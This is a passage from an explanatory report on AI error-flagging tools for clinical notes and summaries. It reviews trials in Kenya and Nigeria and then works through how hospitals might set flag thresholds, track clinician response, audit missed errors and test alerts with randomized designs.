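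How often red flags on treatment were right, 68% of the time, also depends on how common treatment errors were. Korom and colleagues' results imply that about 53% of treatment plans contained an error, so a red flag was only about 1.9 times as likely on a wrong plan as on a right one. If just 5% of plans had been wrong, the same error rate as in the invented summary of 100 statements, a flag equally good at telling wrong plans from right ones would have been right about 9% of the time.

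Clinicians with the tool made fewer errors in March and April. The results imply that treatment errors occurred in about 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it, and diagnostic errors in about 29% and 35%. In February, before the coaching, both differences were much smaller and could have been due to chance. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. Patients' reports a week later showed no clear difference. Of those who answered the phone, 3.8% in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group.

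OpenAI paid for this study and took part in the analysis, so the later trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, is a useful check.

### A randomized trial with patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), reports a trial at all 16 clinics from April to July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analyzed the results for 9,347 patients. They added no incentives to use the tool.

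The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same problem, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this could be due to chance. The plausible range for the tool's effect ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

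The records did look better to the expert physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan were each about 70% higher with the tool. But more specific measures barely changed, and clinicians with the tool were no better at using antibiotics correctly in patients with fever, or at diagnosing high blood pressure or malnutrition.

The experts also examined 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28% of cases.

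Clinicians ignored 23% of alerts, far below the average override rates of 80% to 90% for drug-interaction alerts, although those studies usually didn't count partly followed alerts separately. The response was still poor given how good the advice was, so precise flags may be necessary for a good response but not sufficient. The 92% rate of safe and appropriate advice doesn't show that the alerts were precise, because advice can be safe and appropriate even when the original decision wasn't a mistake.

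### Suggestions for every patient in Nigeria

Red alerts in the Kenyan trial seldom came with bad advice. A study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, tested what happens when bad suggestions are common. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 community health workers wrote care plans for 660 patients, received feedback from a language model and revised the plans. A physician then examined and treated each patient, so the plans never affected care. The feedback had no colors or threshold, and it suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient.

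The researchers used the physician's own plan as the standard. By that standard, 53% of the suggestions would have improved the health worker's plan, 35% would have made it worse, and the rest had no clear effect. Health workers followed 34% of all suggestions. The table, calculated from Abaluck and colleagues' counts, shows how well they told good suggestions from bad ones.

| Type of suggestion | Followed if it moved the plan closer to the physician's | Followed if it moved the plan further away |
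|---|---|---|
| Prescription | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory test | 48% | 45% |
| Advice for the patient | 34% | 11% |
| All suggestions | 37% | 34% |

Health workers had some success filtering out bad suggestions about prescriptions and advice, but almost none with tests. An extra test may seem harmless, so they have less reason to question the suggestion. Many of the bad suggestions were about tests, which is partly why the overall figures are so close. The language model GPT-5 classified suggestions as good or bad and as followed or not, so its mistakes could also have made the difference look smaller.

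The feedback barely improved the plans. The treating physicians, who didn't know which plans had been revised, found an error in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones. Laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infections and anemia showed no significant increase in the number of cases detected. Yet health workers reported that the feedback had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. Users can evidently overrate such help, whereas the translators in the study by Sarti and colleagues underrated their highlights.

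The Nigerian study also casts some doubt on the improvements in Kenya. Senior physicians reviewed the written plans for 59 patients they had never met, chosen mainly because the treating physicians had seen serious problems or large changes. The senior physicians found that the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. The treating physicians found a drop of only 4 points for the same patients, which could be due to chance. The Kenyan physicians who rated diagnoses and treatments also saw only the records, and a language model may improve a record more than it improves the care. The senior physicians had more training, though, so they may have recognized benefits that the treating physicians missed.

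### What carries over to flagged summaries

AI Consult shows that frequent flags don't always lead clinicians to dismiss them. Throughout the study, more than a third of visits initially received a red flag, yet clinicians resolved more of the flags at the end than at the beginning. But the faster software, the coaching and the comparisons with colleagues all came within a few weeks of each other, and every clinician who saw flags had all three, so the study can't separate their effects. The coaching may even have hidden growing fatigue. The study also can't show whether fewer flags would have worked better, because no group of these clinicians received fewer.

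Eleven weeks is also shorter than the many months over which UCLA physicians stopped responding to the depression alert. A typical clinician in Kenya had roughly 140 to 180 study visits that started red. Even at three red flags per visit, the clinician would have seen fewer red flags than the 720 reminders in 90 days that marked UCLA's least responsive group, although the yellow bells would add to the total.

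In the Kenyan clinics, AI Consult's red flags interrupted clinicians while the patient was there and they could still change the decision, whereas flags on a summary are usually passive. A summary tool that used AI Consult's colors but didn't require a response to serious flags would copy only part of the design.

A hospital could easily adapt the left-in-red measure by running the checker again when a physician signs and counting the summaries that still have a red flag. But rewarding physicians for a low rate would be risky, because about 61% of CARE's flags on hospital-course summaries were false, and the right response to a false flag is to leave the sentence alone. In Kenya, the clinicians with the lowest rates ended up leaving no visits in red. Since some red flags were presumably wrong, these clinicians may have changed some decisions, or at least some notes, that were fine.

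## Choosing a threshold and checking that it still works

A flag takes up a clinician's time and may keep an error out of the signed summary. A hospital can choose its threshold by weighing the time spent against the errors prevented. Several of the inputs to this calculation are guesses, so the hospital also has to check how the threshold performs in use.

### When a flag is worth its cost

Five quantities matter for any one statement:

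- *p* is the probability that the statement is wrong.
- *c* is the cost of checking it.
- *B* is the harm avoided if the clinician corrects an error.
- *r* is the probability that the clinician corrects a flagged error.
- *f* is the cost a false flag imposes on later attention, by making the clinician less likely to respond to the next flag.

Showing the flag always costs *c*. If the statement is wrong, the flag brings an average benefit of *rB*. If the statement is correct, the flag costs a further *f*. The flag is therefore worth showing when

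p × rB > c + (1 − p) × f

which rearranges to

p > (c + f) ÷ (rB + f)

The right-hand side is the cut-off, the lowest error probability at which a flag pays for itself.

All the quantities must be in the same unit, such as seconds of clinician time. Suppose a check takes 30 seconds, the hospital would give up 20 minutes of clinician time to prevent one error, and clinicians correct 80% of flagged errors. Then *rB* is 0.80 × 1,200, or 960 seconds. If false flags do no lasting damage, the cut-off is 30 ÷ 960, or 3.1%. If they cause a modest loss of attention, equivalent to 60 seconds per false flag, the cut-off nearly triples to 90 ÷ 1,020, or 8.8%.

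The example overstates the checker's benefit because it assumes that clinicians would miss every error without a flag. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a study of tools for palliative care, similarly accounts for patients who would get the right care without an alert. In the CARE trial, clinicians removed or rewrote 47% of unsupported statements in reviews without flags. If flags raised that to 80%, *r* would be the difference, 33 percentage points, and the cut-offs would rise to 7.6% and 20%. Clinicians on a busy ward probably catch fewer errors unaided than the trial's three reviewers did, so the right cut-offs may lie between these and the original ones.

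Medical researchers use the same reasoning under the name decision curve analysis. *Preparing for the bedside*, which evaluates a model that predicts postpartum depression, gives the standard formula. The net benefit is the number of true positives minus P ÷ (1 − P) times the number of false positives, where P is the cut-off. One correct flag makes up for 31 false ones at a cut-off of 3.1%, and for about 10 at 8.8%.

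A hospital can also set the cut-off by asking clinicians how many false flags they would accept to catch one error, which avoids putting a value on an error. Clinicians who would accept ten have in effect chosen a cut-off of 1 in 11, or 9.1%. *Predicting Prolonged Apnea During Nurse-Administered Procedural Sedation* applies this method to alarms that sound when a sedated patient stops breathing. A cut-off of 50% there means that avoiding a false alarm matters as much as sounding a real one, and a lower cut-off means that sounding the real one matters more.

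### The next flag and the average flag

The cut-off is the minimum probability of error for flagging a single statement, not a target for precision, because most flagged statements are more likely to be wrong than that minimum. Yuan, Kabir and colleagues (2025), in *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms*, simulated alarms for patients whose symptoms were likely to get worse after cancer treatment. For nausea, an alarm went off when the predicted risk was at least 22.9%, and 28.5% of the alarms were correct.

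The difference can change the decision. The table uses the invented example of 100 statements, 5 of them wrong, again and values each flag as above. A correct flag gains 930 seconds (960 minus the 30-second check), and a false flag loses 30 or 90 seconds.

| Threshold | Right flags | False flags | Precision of all flags | Precision of the flags just added | Net gain if f = 0 | Net gain if f = 60 |
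|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 75% | 46 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 0.6 | 4 | 6 | 40% | 17% | 59 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 0.3 | 5 | 20 | 20% | 7% | 68 minutes | 48 minutes |

At a threshold of 0.3, a fifth of all flags are right, which is well above the 8.8% cut-off. But only one of the 15 flags added by lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3 is right. The hospital should stop at 0.6 if false flags wear clinicians down, and otherwise go on to 0.3.

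CARE's flags on hospital-course summaries show the same gap. About 39% of them are right overall, but the stricter setting adds about ten flags for each additional summary left with no missed errors, so only about 10% of the added flags are right. With the example's values, the stricter setting is clearly worthwhile if false flags do no lasting damage, but only just worthwhile if each wastes 60 seconds.

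A hospital needs probabilities to apply the rule, and a checker's score is not automatically a probability. In the note about the tennis player with heart failure, CARE rated a sentence about a follow-up appointment as unsupported in all five of its answers, but GPT-5 labeled it supported. The promise of a nurse's visit got a middling score and was unsupported. A hospital can convert scores to probabilities by sorting a few hundred statements into score bands and having reviewers find the share of errors in each band.

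Bedi and colleagues chose CARE's threshold differently, by limiting the share of summaries that may contain a missed error. They describe their 15% limit as a moderate example, not a clinical recommendation, and suggest a lower one where missed content would be more harmful, such as in a discharge medication plan. This kind of limit is easy to explain to a safety committee, but it doesn't account for how many flags are needed to meet it.

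### When response depends on the number of flags

The rule treats *r* as fixed and accounts for fatigue only through *f*. But each added flag may reduce the response to the others, so a hospital has to consider the total number of errors corrected at each setting.

A hospital-course summary in the CARE data has about 17 sentences and an average of 1.04 errors. CARE's setting produces 2.3 flags per summary, which catch 0.89 of the 1.04 errors. The table compares this setting with two hypothetical ones, a sparse setting with 1 flag that catches 0.52 errors and a dense setting with 8 flags that catch 1.02. Clinicians correct 80% of flagged errors when there is one flag per summary, and unflagged errors stay in the text.

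| What happens to the response | Errors corrected with 1 flag | With 2.3 flags | With 8 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 80% | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Falls by 5% for each extra flag | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Falls by 30% for each extra flag | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

Clinicians correct the most errors with the dense setting if their response rate stays the same as flags are added. But if the rate falls by 30% for each extra flag, they respond to only about 7% of flags in that setting and correct almost no errors.

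The 30% comes from Ancker and colleagues, who compared clinicians who received different numbers of care reminders. It may not apply to flags, and it wasn't measured at this density. The median clinician in their New York study received 3.2 reminders per visit. Clinicians above the median accepted 15.8% of their reminders and those below it accepted 26.7%, which is little evidence of what would happen at eight. The 5% is a rough estimate from the UCLA study, in which physicians responded to 35% of depression alerts that appeared alone and 30% of those that appeared with three or more other reminders. The best setting therefore depends on how clinicians' response changes with the number of flags, which nobody has measured.

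The example is still useful because it shows that a hospital that knows nothing about its own curve takes a much bigger risk with eight flags than with two or three. CARE's 2.3 flags lead to more corrections than a single flag unless the response falls by more than about 34% for each extra flag. Eight flags lead to more corrections than 2.3 flags only if the response falls by less than about 2.4% for each extra flag.

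Checking time also counts against the dense setting. Even if the response stays at 80%, going from 2.3 to 8 flags per summary corrects only about 0.1 more errors and takes nearly three more minutes. That is about 27 minutes for each additional error corrected, more than the 20 minutes the hospital was willing to spend.

The table describes a clinician's response within one summary, so none of this captures desensitization. Over a year of daily use, the response could fall at every density.

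### A fixed number of flags

A hospital that can't estimate *f* could decide how many flags its clinicians have time for and set the threshold to produce that number. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* similarly ties the threshold to the share of patients for whom the hospital wants an alert. The method suits a service with limited staff, since alerts don't help if nobody has time to answer them.

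A limit on total alarms is hard to divide among several predictions. The oncologists who worked with Yuan and colleagues thought that alarms before 10% of treatments would balance fatigue against the need to find high-risk patients. But the system predicted nine symptoms, and when each symptom could trigger alarms before 10% of treatments, alarms preceded 35.7% of treatments overall. The researchers then tried two ways to keep the total at 10%. Giving each symptom an equal share made the alarms more precise but caught fewer cases. Using a single risk threshold of 41% for every symptom produced no alarms for anxiety or nausea, because those symptoms worsened least often.

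A single threshold for a whole summary could have the same result. If wrong dates are common and wrong doses are rare, the checker might use all its allotted flags on dates. A hospital could reserve some flags for medications, but it would have to accept lower precision for those flags.

A budget also works better as a maximum than as a quota. Suppose every 17-sentence summary must have exactly two flags and the summarizer's error rate falls to 1.47%, the rate that Asgari and colleagues measured. Summaries would then average 0.25 errors each, so even a perfect checker would be right on at most one flag in eight. With a maximum, the checker could leave an error-free summary unmarked.

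The budget also has to cover repeated flags. *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* found that the extra work from a risk model depended on the threshold, how clinicians handled repeated alerts for the same patient, and how many of the risks they already knew about. If the software rewrites a draft every morning and flags the same sentence each time, that sentence alone could use up a weekly budget.

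### Different thresholds for different errors

The rule already accounts for severity because *B* can differ between statements. The table holds the 30-second check and the 80% response constant and varies only what the hospital would give up to prevent the error.

| Time worth spending to prevent the error | Example | Cut-off if f = 0 | Cut-off if f = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Admission date off by a day | 12.5% | 30% |
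| 20 minutes | Wrong test result | 3.1% | 8.8% |
| 60 minutes | Wrong dose of a blood thinner | 1.0% | 3.1% |

A dose would be flagged at one-tenth the error probability needed to flag a date. The times are invented, but a panel of clinicians could set real ones for perhaps a dozen subjects in an afternoon.

Clinicians seem to want something like this, but the people who approve alerts may not. In the interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians wanted highly sensitive alerts only for critical problems, but those who governed the alerts wanted high sensitivity in all circumstances, which led to too many alerts. A committee has an incentive to ask for high sensitivity because it may have to answer for a missed error, while other people have to deal with the false flags.

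CARE does not weight errors by severity, which Bedi and colleagues leave to future work. Weighting by severity would add a new source of mistakes, because software would have to judge how much each statement matters. Sorting statements by subject is cruder but easier to check. For example, any statement that names a drug and a dose could get the lower cut-off, whatever else it says.

### Prominent flags and quiet ones

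A hospital can also vary how flags look, requiring a response to a few and letting the reader pass over others. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial at Vanderbilt's neurology clinics that measured how much the display matters. A model estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. If the risk was at least 2%, the software prompted the clinician to assess the patient in person, either with a pop-up window and an icon or with the icon alone. Clinicians with the icon alone had to notice it in a side panel and hover over it to see the details.

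Clinicians decided to assess the patient in 42% of 289 visits with the pop-up and 4% of 307 visits with only the icon. They documented an assessment in 22% of visits with the pop-up and 4% with only the icon. The documented rate for similar patients a year earlier was 8%, so the icon alone seems to have had no benefit.

The trial provides limited evidence about flags for two reasons. Each clinician saw only about four pop-ups in six months, far too few for fatigue to develop, and an icon in a side panel is easier to overlook than a highlighted sentence in a text the clinician has to read anyway. Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019) remarked in *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support* that quiet alerts may cause less fatigue but that researchers had done little to assess their usability.

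The argument for many quiet flags is that skipping one takes almost no effort. In the formula, *c* falls when clinicians check only the flags that look doubtful to them, which justifies a lower cut-off. Using many flags also leaves fewer errors in the unmarked text. In the earlier example, eight flags leave 0.02 errors per summary unmarked, compared with 0.15 at CARE's setting. This reduction matters if clinicians are going to skim unmarked sentences whatever the hospital tells them.

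Few flags look like the safer starting point, because readers may respond less as flags multiply, even when the flags don't interrupt them. The depression alert at UCLA was passive, and physicians still responded to it less after seeing hundreds of other reminders. Lightly shading half the sentences on a page also gives a hurried reader no guidance. Eight flags are better than two or three only if readers respond to each one almost as often.

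A two-tier display is a compromise. On hospital-course summaries, CARE's default threshold would produce about 1.9 prominent flags per summary. The 0.4 that the stricter setting adds could appear as less noticeable marks, or only when the reader asks for them. The hospital would have to track readers' response to the prominent flags separately, in case the additional flags reduce it.

### Recording the response to each flag

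A hospital can't estimate *r* without recording whether clinicians accept or reject each flag, which the CARE trial did not do. A usable log would record each flag's score and subject, whether the clinician opened the source passage, whether the sentence changed before signing, and which versions of the summarizer and checker were running. A "checked, correct" button would help identify false flags, though clinicians in a hurry might press it without looking.

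Clicks alone can be a misleading measure of whether clinicians act on an alert. In the Vanderbilt trial, when clinicians who saw the pop-up clicked that they would do an assessment, they documented one in only 52% of those visits.

Ray and colleagues recommend watching for a sustained fall in appropriate responses. For flags on real errors, the appropriate response is a correction, so the hospital can compare the share corrected in one period with the share in another. The number of right flags it needs in each period follows from the usual formula for comparing two proportions. To detect a fall from 80% to 65%:

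n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ (0.80 − 0.65)² ≈ 135

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of mistaking chance variation for a real change, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. At 39% precision, getting 135 correct flags takes about 350 flags, or about 150 hospital-course summaries per period. Detecting a smaller fall, or using less precise flags, requires far more summaries.

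| Fall in response | Right flags per period | All flags at 39% precision | All flags at 13% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 65% | 135 | 350 | 1,040 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 | 2,800 | 8,400 |

A busy hospital could detect the larger fall within weeks, but a single ward might need months and might never detect the smaller fall. Monitoring also gets harder as summarizers improve, because real errors become rarer. Walsh and colleagues needed only 75 patients in each group because they expected a much larger difference, 20% against 5%.

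These are minimum figures. The formula assumes the flags are independent, but one clinician may correct nearly everything and another almost nothing, so 135 flags read by five people provide less information than 135 read by fifty. Comparing the same clinicians in both periods partly corrects for this. Reviewers also have to decide which flags were right, preferably without knowing how the clinician responded, and they will often disagree.

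### Checking the unflagged text

A log of flags doesn't include the errors that the checker missed. If the checker began to miss wrong doses, its flags might even look more precise. Reviewers have to compare unflagged statements with the patient's record to find these errors.

Checking unflagged sentences is slow because few of them contain errors. CARE leaves about 0.15 errors among the 15 or so unflagged sentences in each hospital-course summary, or roughly 1 in 100. Reviewers who read 150 summaries in full would check more than 2,000 unflagged sentences and find about 22 errors. They could find more for the same effort by concentrating on sentences that scored just below the threshold and on subjects such as doses. They would still need to sample some of the rest, because an error with a very low risk score, though rare, reveals a blind spot that changing the threshold won't fix.

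A hospital can test the checker more cheaply by planting errors. To meet the standard in Leapfrog Group's *CPOE Evaluation Tool Guidance* (2025), US hospitals must show in a test that their medication ordering software can alert physicians to at least 60% of frequent serious medication errors. A hospital could create a similar set of fictional patients, add wrong doses to their summaries, leave out allergies, and rerun the test after every software update. Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, so a good result wouldn't prove that the checker works on real summaries. But a sudden drop in the share of errors caught would still be a clear warning.

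The audit can also show whether flags make clinicians less careful. Reviewers would compare the share of unflagged errors that clinicians corrected in summaries with flags to the share of errors they corrected in similar summaries without any flags. A lower share in the flagged summaries would suggest that clinicians were relying too much on the checker.

### Hiding flags and testing thresholds at random

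Before clinicians see any flags, a hospital can run the checker in the background and have reviewers judge what it would have flagged. Vanderbilt tested its suicide risk model this way, and Walsh and colleagues used the results to estimate how many patients to expect each week. Such a test measures the number and precision of flags without distracting clinicians, but it can't show how clinicians will respond to them.

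To measure the response, the hospital has to show different clinicians different things. Experience with kidney injury alerts shows why a before-and-after comparison isn't enough. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that seven of ten nonrandomized studies found better patient outcomes after hospitals introduced such alerts. The three earlier randomized trials were less favorable, and one found more deaths with the alerts in non-teaching hospitals.

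NYU Langone Health has made randomized tests of alerts fairly routine. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) describes how it did so after the number of alerts in its record system grew from 13 to 117 in five years. The team interviewed and watched users, designed alternatives, and assigned patients or clinics to different versions for about four to six weeks. Its reports showed which parts of an alert users clicked and which they ignored. The team chose safety measures before each launch. It also persuaded the hospital's ethics board that most such tests were quality improvement and needed no separate review.

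An alert asked nurses to order flu vaccines, and many nurses wrongly believed they needed a doctor's signature. Adding a line to correct this made almost no difference in a randomized test, with 23.1 alerts per patient per day compared with 23.6 for the old version. The team then found that a dismissed alert came back the next time the nurse filed any notes. Removing the dismiss button, along with later changes such as adding ways to postpone the alert, cut the number to 7.3.

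*Data‐Driven Implementation Trials*, a 2025 review, reports that this reduction did not lower vaccine orders. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence from the first test because the team did not randomize the later versions. The share of patients who met the vaccination requirement was 90.8% during the first test, then 87.7% and 89.0% afterwards, in different months.

In a second experiment, the team tried three messages and several images to encourage doctors to counsel smokers. After three rounds and more than 54,000 displayed alerts, no message or image had a clear advantage. The experiment randomized whole clinics, which can produce groups that already differ. Before any change, doctors in one group of clinics accepted 26% of the alerts and doctors in the other two groups accepted 21%, so the team had to adjust for differences between clinics.

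If a hospital tested flag density by randomly assigning each summary to a sparse or dense setting, it could detect overload, because the same clinician would see two flags on one summary and eight on the next. It would miss desensitization, because every clinician would see the same mixture over time. To detect desensitization, the hospital would have to randomize clinicians instead and keep each on one setting for months, which would require many more clinicians.

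A hospital could test whether flags reduce errors at all by withholding every flag from a random tenth of summaries. This is ethically questionable because the hospital would be hiding warnings it already has. It could partly address this objection by always showing flags on doses and allergies and withholding only those near the cut-off, where the benefit is most doubtful. Withholding one flag from a page that shows others would be riskier than withholding them all, because the clinician could assume the unmarked sentence is safe.

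Record software can already carry out the steps of a randomized trial. Barnado, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Report in Using a Laboratory-Based Decision Support Alert*, used a silent background alert to randomize patients with a positive antibody test. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* describes a trial at University College Hospital in London, which tested an alert that suggested limiting fluids for patients with heart failure. The hospital screened, enrolled and randomized patients and collected their outcomes through the record system, without a dedicated research team.

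### When the summarizer or the hospital changes

A threshold suits one combination of summarizer, checker and type of document. For example, when 6.1% of all statements are wrong, a statement with a certain score might have a 10% chance of being wrong and be worth flagging. If a new summarizer cuts the error rate to 1.47% and the checker separates right from wrong statements equally well, a statement with the same score has only a 2.5% chance of being wrong. That is below even the 3.1% cut-off, so the statement is no longer worth flagging.

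When the hospital revisits the threshold, it must decide whether to keep the threshold itself constant or the share of summaries with a missed error. An unchanged threshold would produce fewer flags as summaries improve, but keeping the share of summaries with a missed error constant could produce many more, as it did when Bedi and colleagues tried other summarizers with CARE. Automatically resetting the threshold to meet the old safety target could suddenly triple the number of flags.

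Resetting the threshold also requires newly labeled documents. With fewer than 19, CARE can't guarantee its target for omissions, so it flags every sentence in the record. On hospital-course summaries, the number of flags per record falls from 99 with 25 labeled documents to 84 with 50 and 79 with 100. The labeled documents also have to resemble the ones clinicians will read. When Bedi and colleagues set the threshold for unsupported statements on short discharge summaries and applied it to long ones, 17.5% of the long summaries had a missed error, above the 15% limit.

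Poor labels can also make a threshold look safer than it is. In a deliberately pessimistic simulation, Bedi and colleagues removed labels from errors that the checker also tended to miss. The share of discharge summaries with a missed error rose to 27%, although the procedure still appeared to meet its target. A hospital runs this risk if it uses one language model to label errors and a closely related one to flag them. Having clinicians label some of the documents would reduce the risk.

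Flags can also get worse without any change to the software. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 1,500 interruptive alerts at Mayo Clinic and found that 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of the 11 had been firing at a steady rate, but the rate for the other three had risen sharply. One of those three warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the infection. Its rate surged in April 2023, around the time Mayo stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Technical staff found no fault in the alert's logic and no change to the software.

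Mayo's dashboards showed the surge, but staff interviews were needed to explain it, so its review process uses both data and staff input. Analysts look for alerts whose frequency has at least doubled, and a panel of more than thirty clinicians, pharmacists, managers and technical staff considers why each alert exists and why people override it. Anyone who proposes a new alert must report on its value within three months of launch. *Giving Your Electronic Health Record a Checkup After COVID-19* reports that each alert at NYU has an owner who receives automated requests to review how often it fires, and that the hospital starts with alerts that are frequent and often overridden.

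Flags need a similar arrangement, organized by subject and ward because they don't come from a fixed list of rules. A new template for progress notes, for instance, might move the medication list to a place where the checker doesn't look, and every correct dose would then appear unsupported. A weekly count of flags by subject would show the jump within days, long before the hospital had collected the 135 right flags it needs to detect a fall in clinicians' response.
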